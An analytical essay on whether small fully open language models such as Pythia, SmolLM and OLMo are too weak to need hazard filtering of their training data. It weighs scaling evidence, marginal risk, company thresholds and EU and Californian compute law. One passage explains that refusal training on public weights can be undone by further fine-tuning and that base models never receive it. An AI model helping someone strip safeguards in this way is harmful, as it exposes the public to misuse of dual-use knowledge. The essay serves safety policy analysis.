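# Do small and mid-size fully open language models stay below hazardous capability thresholds?

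## Fully open models and hazardous knowledge

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers run a very large amount of text through it and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The trained model can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Most developers keep some or all of this process private, but a few projects publish everything: the finished model, the training text, the training code and usually copies of the model saved during training. The best known are Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI; SmolLM, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing models; and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit.

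The training text comes mostly from the web, with scientific papers and code mixed in, and some of it bears on dangerous subjects such as harmful pathogens, toxic chemicals or breaking into computers. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three projects has removed such text on the scale that researchers have since tried. One reason, sometimes stated but more often implied, is that models this small are too weak to be dangerous. This argument from size is reasonable, but it depends on how small models behave, and they changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026.

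### Parameters, tokens and stages

The internal numbers are the model's parameters, and people usually call the file that holds them the weights. Model names often include the parameter count. Pythia-12B, for example, has about 12 billion (11,846,072,320). Text reaches the model as tokens, which are chunks about as long as a short word or part of a long one. EleutherAI describes a language model's core function as taking a string of text and predicting the next token. During training, the program predicts a token, compares it with the one that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Pythia's training took 143,000 of these adjustments, each averaged over about two million tokens, or just under 300 billion tokens in all.

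Developers now train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses bulk text, mostly web pages. Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, continues on a much smaller mix of high-quality text. For the second OLMo generation, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, put pretraining at 90 to 95% of the total computation and midtraining at 5 to 10%. Their midtraining mix had a larger share of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and the best web pages, partly to expose the model to more science and technology. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not behave like an assistant.

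Post-training makes the assistant. Developers show the model example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The amounts of text involved are tiny by comparison. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports 11.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 8 billion tokens of training on example conversations, or less than a tenth of one percent. (Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for something else, a stretch of training on long documents and worked reasoning. The OLMo sense is the one used here.)

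### How facts get into the weights

Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A page that gives Budapest as the capital of Hungary shifts the parameters slightly towards predicting "Budapest" in later sentences about Hungary's capital. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the pretraining data and tracked the probability the model assigned to them over time. The knowledge built up through many small updates and faded unless the training text repeated the facts.

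*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed, with both correlational and causal evidence, that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many pretraining documents mention the same people, places or things. Larger models did better on rare facts, but by the paper's estimate, models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest facts well.

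Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured how model size affects recall of six kinds of harmless facts. They gave 31 models plain sentences to complete, with no hints. Pythia's average score rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Smaller models did much worse on some kinds of fact than others. They had the common facts but lacked many of the rare ones. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more on official languages and world capitals, while every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored zero on who wrote which book.

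There is even a formula for this. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of published works to niches with fewer than fifty, and checked automatically whether the references were real. To the results of 16 models of conventional design they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

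Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The constants α, β and γ are fitted, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74 to 94% within a single family. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters add roughly 0.22 to the quality score in three of the four families, while ten times as much literature adds about 0.08. The curve is flat at the bottom, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.054. Nearly all the references from this open-weight Alibaba model, which has 8 billion parameters, were invented.

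This is good evidence for the argument from size. Detailed weapons knowledge is much rarer in public text than the name of Hungary's capital, so a small model should hold little of it, and a very small one almost none. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work estimating that models store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters can store about 8 gigabytes, while OLMo 2's pretraining mix contains 22 terabytes of text. The model therefore can't retain nearly all of that text, and it loses the rare material first.

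8 gigabytes can still hold the text of thousands of books, and the developer partly controls which ones. S in the formula depends on the data mix, and a midtraining stage that gives academic papers more weight raises the frequency of technical subjects without adding parameters. Recalling a citation also falls far short of giving someone practical help. The models in the fit came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, none of which is fully open.

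### Open weights and full openness

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer published the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), quotes the institute's James Landay, who calls weights without the rest "open distribution", since users still cannot find out what went into the model.

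In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the model at the end of every training stage, along with intermediate checkpoints. They also published the exact tokens of each data mix and the larger pools they drew them from, which hold 9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes outside researchers who searched Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints and showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

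Full openness helps safety auditors, who can search the training text for hazardous material, which is impossible when only the weights are public. It also lets anyone else do the same search, or change the data and train again using the published recipe. A full rerun of Olmo 3 at 32 billion parameters would be expensive, since Ettinger and colleagues put their own run at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at market rates. Continuing from a published checkpoint avoids most of that cost.

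A release is also permanent. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline, according to Stanford HAI, and the company could comply because the models ran on servers it controlled. Such an order would do little against a model that people have already copied to their own machines. Hugging Face counted 133,722 downloads of Pythia-12B in one month, and Pythia's licence lets anyone with a copy modify and redistribute it.

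### Filtering and refusals

Hazard filtering means removing text about weapons-related or other dual-use subjects (ones with both peaceful and harmful applications) from a model's training data. Developers already routinely filter data for quality. Walsh and colleagues, for instance, excluded code from GitHub repositories with fewer than two stars. Hazard filtering uses similar tools, and researchers have measured what it removes and its drawbacks.

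Developers who leave hazardous text in the training data usually rely on refusal training, which shows the model many examples of declining dangerous requests during post-training. This helps a fair amount when the model runs on a company's server, because users can only send it prompts. Once the weights are public, a user can train the model further on examples of answering. Refusal training is a small part of the model's training, so a small amount of further training can undo it, and the model still has the hazardous knowledge. With a fully open model, the user may not even need to do this, because the project has normally also published the base model, which never went through refusal training. All the Pythia models are base models.

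### Uplift and marginal risk

Whether the facts matter depends on what people can do with them. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. As a harmless example, suppose a beginner with a cookbook and an internet connection bakes a decent loaf on six tries out of ten, and on seven out of ten with a chatbot as well. The chatbot's uplift is one more decent loaf in every ten tries, even if its advice about bread is impressive, because the beginner could already bake a decent loaf most of the time without it.

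Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and sources make possible. A release adds much less risk when similar ones are already available. By this standard, a small fully open model looks harmless almost automatically, because far larger open-weight models can already be downloaded. Stanford HAI describes one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as having 2.8 trillion parameters, almost ninety times as many as the largest OLMo.

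The marginal-risk defence differs from the argument from size. A project could concede that its model would help someone do harm and still say that the release changed nothing. The argument from size is the stronger claim that the model would not help much in the first place, so it can fail even when marginal risk is low.

### The families by size and date

"Small" can mean few parameters or little training. To compare models on both, developers estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters.

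| Family | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training tokens (largest model) | Approximate compute (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 | Eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2024 and July 2025 | 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion; then 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | 2024–2025 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 6.6 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
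| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Olmicro | Ai2 | November 2026 | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 9 × 10²² FLOP |

SmolLM3 has a quarter of Pythia-12B's parameters and more than nine times its training compute. Parameter counts from different years are not comparable, in other words, and the test scores bear this out. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, whereas the smallest Olmicro, with about one fortieth of the parameters, answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. (A chance score does not mean an empty memory, either: this is the same Pythia-12B that completed 53% of Fouilhé and colleagues' factual sentences.)

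Performance has also changed among models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues compare the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant with Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of equal size that writes out its reasoning before answering. The score rose from 4.6% to 80.6% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and from 36.4% to 57.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell from 37.2% to 30.9% on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about subjects of varying fame. Size therefore seems to limit what a model remembers much more than how well it reasons, so the argument from size depends on which of the two matters more for doing harm.

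Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* lists the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 as the newest of its text models, and Ai2's news from August to November 2026 mentions no Olmo language model above 32 billion parameters. Larger models may follow, since in October Ai2 released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token and so can grow with less added compute. Other groups have already published fully open models with 70 billion parameters, including Apertus and K2-V2. The three families here stop at 32 billion, and the question is whether their small size limits hazardous capabilities without hazard filtering.

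## What the Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo projects have said about size and danger

No public statement from the three projects seems to give small size as the reason for leaving hazardous text in the training data. EleutherAI came closest in 2021, when it defended releasing large models partly by arguing that models of that scale had caused no catastrophe, but it did not discuss what to leave out of the training text. Ai2 has defended its releases on grounds of marginal risk, and Hugging Face says almost nothing about misuse in its main SmolLM documents.

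### EleutherAI and GPT-3

By EleutherAI's own account, three people started the group in July 2020 as an online chat server, hoping to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Outsiders could use GPT-3, OpenAI's new 175-billion-parameter language model, only through the company's servers. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), OpenAI had at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, over "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", then released it later in 2019.

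EleutherAI released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in mid-2021. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, responded to safety concerns in a post on the group's blog, "Why Release a Large Language Model?" The post is undated, but InfoQ reported on it that July.

The post, which is mostly about research, argued that researchers without a big company behind them needed a large model to work on. EleutherAI thought that a future, far more powerful system might be a scaled-up version of existing models, and that some abilities worth studying appear only at larger sizes. Because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, the group was "quite confident that models of this scale are not world-endingly dangerous". It thought researchers had some time before models became truly dangerous, but did not claim to know how much. It said it would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters,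 because nobody could know what such a system might do.

EleutherAI also argued in the post that releasing its models added little risk. It attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple the method was. Any well-funded group could now follow it, and the post lists six large models that others had already built. EleutherAI also expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Leahy had made a similar point to the press, and VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the spread of GPT-3-type models would "not be meaningfully derailed" by EleutherAI's decision either way.

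The part about GPT-3 is the closest any of the three projects has come to a written argument from size, but it doesn't support much. EleutherAI discussed two dangers, a takeover by malicious AI and an internet full of cheap, convincing text. Helping someone make or use a weapon is a different kind of danger, and a model far too weak to end the world could still do it. GPT-3 had also existed for only about a year, on servers where OpenAI could monitor its use and cut people off. A year without disaster under those conditions is weak evidence about a model that anyone can download and retrain.

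EleutherAI named one scale it considered safe, 175 billion parameters, and one it would refuse to release, about 5,700 times larger. It gave no rule for sizes in between. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, falls in that range. It is 16 times the size of GPT-3 and more than 350 times smaller than the size EleutherAI said it would withhold.

All three families have far fewer than 175 billion parameters, so the post covers them by that measure. By training compute, however, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models are larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual estimate of its compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Pythia-12B used about a fifteenth of that. The OLMo 2 model used about four times as much as GPT-3 and the Olmo 3 model about three and a half times as much, each with less than a fifth of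 GPT-3's parameters. Applying EleutherAI's 2021 reasoning to Olmo 3 therefore requires assuming that parameters are the right measure of scale.

In an online discussion after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, said that the group's models were "far behind the frontier" and that releasing them therefore added very little to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). She was right that the model was far behind, since it was trained on about 470 billion tokens, with less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. But she was answering the worry that open releases speed up the race to AGI, and a model that adds nothing to that race can still contain knowledge that would help someone do harm. Distance from the frontier is also a poor measure of absolute ability, because the frontier moves and a model that trails badly in 2026 can be well ahead of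 the best models of 2021.

### Defences of openness that do not depend on size

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) devote a section of *GPT-NeoX-20B* to their decision to release the model, and their argument there never relies on the model being small. To their knowledge, it was the largest publicly released model of its conventional type. In the introduction, they give its size as a reason to release it, because many of the most interesting abilities of language models appear only above a certain number of parameters, so researchers can't study them in a small model.

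They argued that giving outside researchers access would help prevent harm, and listed papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. They also argued that allowing only companies and governments access would not prevent harm, because organisations rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual".

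That last claim is plausible for propaganda or surveillance but less so for weapons, because a government with a weapons programme has its own scientists and doesn't need a chatbot. Hazard filtering mostly guards against individuals and small groups who lack that expertise, and these are the people a free download reaches. Black and colleagues noted that GPT-NeoX-20B ran most economically on a pair of high-end gaming graphics cards or a single professional one, and they hoped to reduce the cost further. This was good for research, but it also meant that a determined hobbyist could already run the model. Adapting it took much more computing power.

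Ai2 released the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. In the ethics statement of *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) accept that people might use the models in unintended ways that cause harm, but give two reasons for releasing them anyway. They argue that open research would speed up work on understanding and reducing those harms, and that a stricter licence for OLMo "would not remove the overall risk in the field" because several comparable models had come out under very permissive licences in the previous year. The second reason is a marginal-risk argument about licences, and it doesn't obviously carry over to training data, because a malicious user can ignore a licence but can't get knowledge from a model that never learned it.

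EleutherAI's later statements emphasise transparency. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Biderman said that closed models are no safer and that "their dangers are just hidden". She said that the safety filters on commercial chatbots do more to make models look safe than to make them safe, and that users easily get around them. She argued that because developers can't foresee every use of a model, they should publish enough for the people deploying it to judge for themselves.

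Biderman's criticism of safety filters is a good argument for filtering hazardous text out of the training data. If safeguards that developers add after training come off easily, the natural alternative is to change what the model learns. She did not propose this in the statement, but she did ask whether a model can derive scientific facts that its training data never states. If models can do this well, removing the explicit text protects less than it seems to.

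In the model card published with Pythia-12B, EleutherAI states that the Pythia models are for research and not for deployment, warns that they may produce offensive text, and asks anyone building on them to carry out their own risk assessment. The card doesn't mention weapons. Asking users to assess the risks makes sense for an honest company adapting the model for customers, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to cause harm.

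Ai2's fullest recent statement, a July 2026 post on who gets to understand AI, does not discuss misuse. In it, Ai2 argues that trust requires evidence outsiders can check, that universities and nonprofits need open models because they can't rebuild them from scratch, and that American researchers increasingly depend on capable open models from abroad. The post doesn't mention weapons, model size or filtering, so it doesn't give Ai2's current view of dangerous knowledge in Olmo. Companies rarely list drawbacks in posts about the benefits of openness, so the omission proves little about what people at Ai2 think.

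### What the projects filter

All three projects remove large amounts of text before training because of concerns about quality, legality, privacy and offensive content.

Of the three projects, Pythia filtered its training data least. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used the Pile, an English collection of about 825 gigabytes that EleutherAI had assembled from 22 sources. Black and colleagues list biomedical papers, patent text and code from GitHub among those sources. Biderman and colleagues chose the Pile because it was free and public, gave better results than the popular web collections, and had already been used to train many other models. They trained one set of eight models on the original Pile and another on a copy with near-duplicate passages removed, which left 207 billion tokens.

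Biderman and colleagues did this because they wanted a baseline that other researchers could compare with their own work, not because of the models' size. Pythia was built to study how models learn, and unusual data would have made it a worse baseline. In one experiment, they changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of the training text and retrained the models, which then showed less gender bias on a targeted test. The same approach would have worked for a study of hazardous text, and EleutherAI has since carried out a filtering study.

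Ai2 filtered far more for the first OLMo models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned about 200 terabytes of raw text into an 11-terabyte dataset of 3 trillion tokens. They dropped web pages that were mostly not in English, which removed 61.7% of the web data by size, and then paragraphs that simple rules flagged as junk, such as fragments without closing punctuation. They then trained two classifiers on a public collection of toxic online comments, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect obscene or sexual content, and deleted any web sentence that scored above a set level.

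Soldaini and colleagues also removed personal information, and they left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits, even though other developers had trained on it. They explain that openness forced these choices, since a project that publishes its data has legal and ethical problems that one that keeps its data private can avoid. So Ai2 had already accepted, for privacy and copyright, that a fully open project may need to remove text because publishing it is risky. Groeneveld and colleagues list much the same problems among OLMo's limitations: toxic language, personal information and copyrighted text.

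None of these filters would catch much dangerous science. A classifier trained on insulting comments is unlikely to flag a technical passage in neutral journal prose. Ai2 also ran it only on Dolma's web pages, not on its 38.8 million scientific papers, which make up about 2% of the dataset's tokens.

Scientific text had become much more prominent in the training data by Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues added a new collection of academic PDFs, partly to train the model on long documents. The papers longer than 8,000 tokens alone total 640 billion tokens, roughly nine times the size of Dolma's scientific papers. Most of this text is surely harmless, and a model that reads papers well has benign uses. But the added papers also make technical topics more frequent in the training text, which helps the model recall them.

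Of the three projects, SmolLM's developers filter their training data most heavily, and only for educational value. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *SmolLM2* that data matters especially for small models, which must use their limited capacity for core knowledge rather than incidental facts. Their web text came largely from FineWeb-Edu, 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier had marked as educational. For mathematics, they cut 7.1 billion web pages to 6.7 million in the strictest version of the set. For code, they trained a separate classifier for each of 15 programming languages and kept about 125 billion of 450 billion tokens.

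The SmolLM2 team used one safety tool, Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe content. It helped them screen about a million synthetic conversations for post-training, but they did not use it to screen the 11 trillion tokens of pretraining text. In the report's impact statement, they write that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is stock wording that a leading machine learning conference offers to authors, so it shows only that the team didn't think the subject needed its own discussion.

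For SmolLM3, Hugging Face published the exact proportions of web text, code and mathematics at each stage of training without mentioning weapons, dual-use subjects or safety filtering. An early draft of the model card warns only about factual errors, inconsistency and bias. The most informative document is the training data summary, which follows the template of the EU's AI Office. In its section on unwanted content, Hugging Face leaves filtering to the people who curated each dataset and adds that classifiers for "highly educational" text make illegal content less likely.

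That is probably true of illegal content. But most dual-use knowledge is legal, and a lot of it is highly educational. Such a classifier should favour university-level microbiology, for example. In a test by Ben Allal and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 35.5% for one trained on a more conversational web collection. The filter concentrated academic knowledge, as intended. Depending on how the classifier treats specialist material, it could leave a model with more hazardous knowledge than unfiltered web text would.

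SmolLM3's data includes a collection of scientific papers from Ai2, and many developers outside EleutherAI trained on the Pile. If every project leaves decisions about hazardous text to dataset curators, and the curators filter only for quality, nobody makes those decisions. Sharing data could also help, since one well-filtered dataset would improve every model trained on it.

### The argument as numbered premises

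Put together in its strongest form, the case against hazard filtering runs like this:

1. A model needs a certain scale before it can materially help someone cause severe harm.
2. This model is below that scale.
3. Stronger models are already public, so releasing this one adds little risk.
4. Hazard filtering has a cost.

Therefore the project need not filter.

| Premise | Who has said something like it | Section that tests it |
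|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard needs scale | EleutherAI, about "world-ending" danger only | Choosing a threshold to measure a small model against; Reading a hazardous-knowledge score |
| 2. This model is below it | EleutherAI, about models of GPT-3's scale | How scores change from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters; What further training and search tools add to a small model |
| 3. Stronger models are public | EleutherAI, in the form that others can build them; Groeneveld and colleagues, about licences | Deciding when a fully open project should start filtering |
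| 4. Filtering has a cost | Nobody directly; Biderman and colleagues and Soldaini and colleagues value comparability with standard data | What filtering removes and what it costs |

Hugging Face appears nowhere in the middle column, because its SmolLM documents take no position on any of the four.

The argument from size is premises 1 and 2, and the marginal-risk defence is premise 3. Either could be enough alone. This is easier to see as a rough sum. Filtering is worth doing when

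p × m × H > c

Filtering is worthwhile if p × m × H > c, where p is the probability that the unfiltered model would materially help someone do severe harm, m is the share of that help they couldn't get from other public models, H is the harm that filtering would then prevent, and c is the cost of filtering. The argument from size implies that p is tiny, and the marginal-risk defence implies that m is tiny. But H may be so large that filtering is worthwhile even if both defences are mostly right. For illustration, if H is 1,000 times c and p and m are both 5%, then p × m × H is 2.5 times c. If p or m is close enough to zero, filtering isn't worth its cost.

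Biderman and colleagues found some evidence that scale matters. From about 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on tasks whose key terms were more common in the training data, while the smaller models largely didn't. Frequent exposure to a term seems to help only models above a certain size.

Ben Allal and colleagues found that SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored above chance on MMLU in its ordinary multiple-choice form, which earlier work had found small models struggle with. They trained it on about 8 trillion tokens, and suggest that long training can give a small model abilities that people associate with larger ones. Groeneveld and colleagues report that after Ai2's first OLMo release, better data and training raised MMLU scores by 24 points to 52% without a change in model size. A project therefore can't assume that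 a threshold check on one 7-billion-parameter model will hold for the next. Olmo 3's scores on WMDP, the public multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge, allow a more direct check.

The claim that stronger models are already public has become more accurate over time. It was literally false when EleutherAI released GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, because GPT-3 was not available for download and EleutherAI's models were among the best that were. EleutherAI relied instead on the claim that others could build equivalents, which is weaker, since a person who can't train a model can still download one. By 2024 Groeneveld and colleagues could point to actual releases, and by 2026 the largest open-weight models were far stronger than any Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size and similar strength, and note that Alibaba never released its base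 version. The finished assistants may be interchangeable, but Ai2 did release Olmo 3's base version, so a user who wants a model without any refusal training gets more from Ai2's release.

Nobody in these projects has argued that hazard filtering is too burdensome, but two of the projects had aims that would weigh against any unusual filter. Biderman and colleagues wanted to stay close to common practice. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to match earlier recipes and, when in doubt, to choose whatever maximised performance. These are reasonable aims for research projects, and they may explain the missing filters better than any belief about model size.

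Running a filter seems to take little compute. Soldaini and colleagues' software could process all 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days on a single large rented server. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on text filtered for toxicity also did better on a test of common-sense sentence completion than one trained without the filters. Filtering out hazardous content is harder, because it often sits beside ordinary biology and chemistry that a project wants its model to learn, and a crude filter would remove both.

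## Choosing a threshold to measure a small model against

Checking the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires first defining how capable a dangerous model would be. A small project could use the capability thresholds that large AI companies publish, which describe what a dangerous model could help someone do. It could also use the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, which are amounts of training computation, or uplift trials, in which researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how they do. Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo are all far below the legal thresholds that trigger safety duties, but that is little evidence of how they would fare against the other two standards.

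### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could produce a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

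OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with occasional deeper investigations to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests and uses the results as indicators for chemistry as well.

The definition of High leaves much to judgment. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The wording may also change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun a rewrite after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

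Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. A model reaches the main threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower threshold for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The lower threshold is more useful for assessing a small model, which would presumably reach it first.

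Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each threshold. It sets an alert level below the main threshold, and models that reach it get a closer assessment, with outside experts if needed. The testers try to give the model the extra software and computing time that real users might give it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, points out that much of this depends on the company's own judgment.

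Anthropic also has two thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones. Under its 2025 policy, a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The upper threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May. It now publishes risk reports on all its deployed models, and a trust that helps oversee the company can request outside review of them.

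The three companies' lower thresholds all concern people with limited skills or resources. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also compare the model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI by using 2021 as its baseline and Google DeepMind explicitly. A small open model could therefore cross such a threshold even if people can already download much better models. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In effect, the companies treat the argument that a model is too small to cross a threshold and the argument that it adds little risk beyond existing models as separate steps.

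Google DeepMind comes close to endorsing the argument from size. It treats any model below all of its thresholds as an acceptable risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. It also considers size, among other factors, when deciding whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment. But it first assesses the model family against the thresholds, which a project that cites only its parameter count has not done.

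OpenAI used a similar argument about its own models. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. Three months later it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May. It had not shown that the model had reached the company's lower threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

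A small project's own testing will probably have gaps, since the companies' testing did. In a 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It had also planned to keep a safety margin for models six times larger in scale, but found that it couldn't use its methods to predict that far ahead with confidence. A small project is therefore unlikely to be able to work out from a parameter count how much more scale would take its model over a threshold.

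The newest tests would also be hard for a small project to copy. In one, described by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI asked a model to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. A small fully open model would probably do badly on such a test. However, the test measures help with new research, and the argument from size is mostly about whether a beginner could follow old research.

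### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has two relevant compute thresholds, which serve different purposes. The higher one is in the Act itself. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on factors such as test results, training data and number of users.

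The lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. It is an indicative test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it applies to models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they use a free licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary, which is probably why Hugging Face produced a summary for SmolLM3. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

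California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SB 53 has no general exemption for open models, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This resembles a marginal-risk test, except that other AI models don't count as existing sources.

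The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, is enough to see where the three families fall.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion × 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.7 billion × 5.3 trillion | 8.6 × 10²² | 0.9% |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion × 11.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion × 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
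| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion × 6.6 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% |

The largest, OLMo 2 32B, used about an eighth of the compute that triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk. (Pretraining alone, on about 6 trillion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly a ninth.) The estimate is rough, and the Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But the total would have to be about eight times the estimate to reach the Act's threshold, and about eighty times to reach the one in California's law.

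SmolLM3 used twice the training compute of the EU's lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models, while the much larger Pythia-12B used about a fifth of it. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data are general enough to count. Pythia-12B easily meets that parameter count but falls short of the Commission's later compute threshold.

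### How a compute line can miss a hazardous small model

The compute estimate 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't depend on what the tokens are about, so two identical models trained on the same number of tokens would have the same compute even if only one of them saw hazardous text. Hazard filtering therefore changes what a model knows without moving it towards or away from any legal compute threshold.

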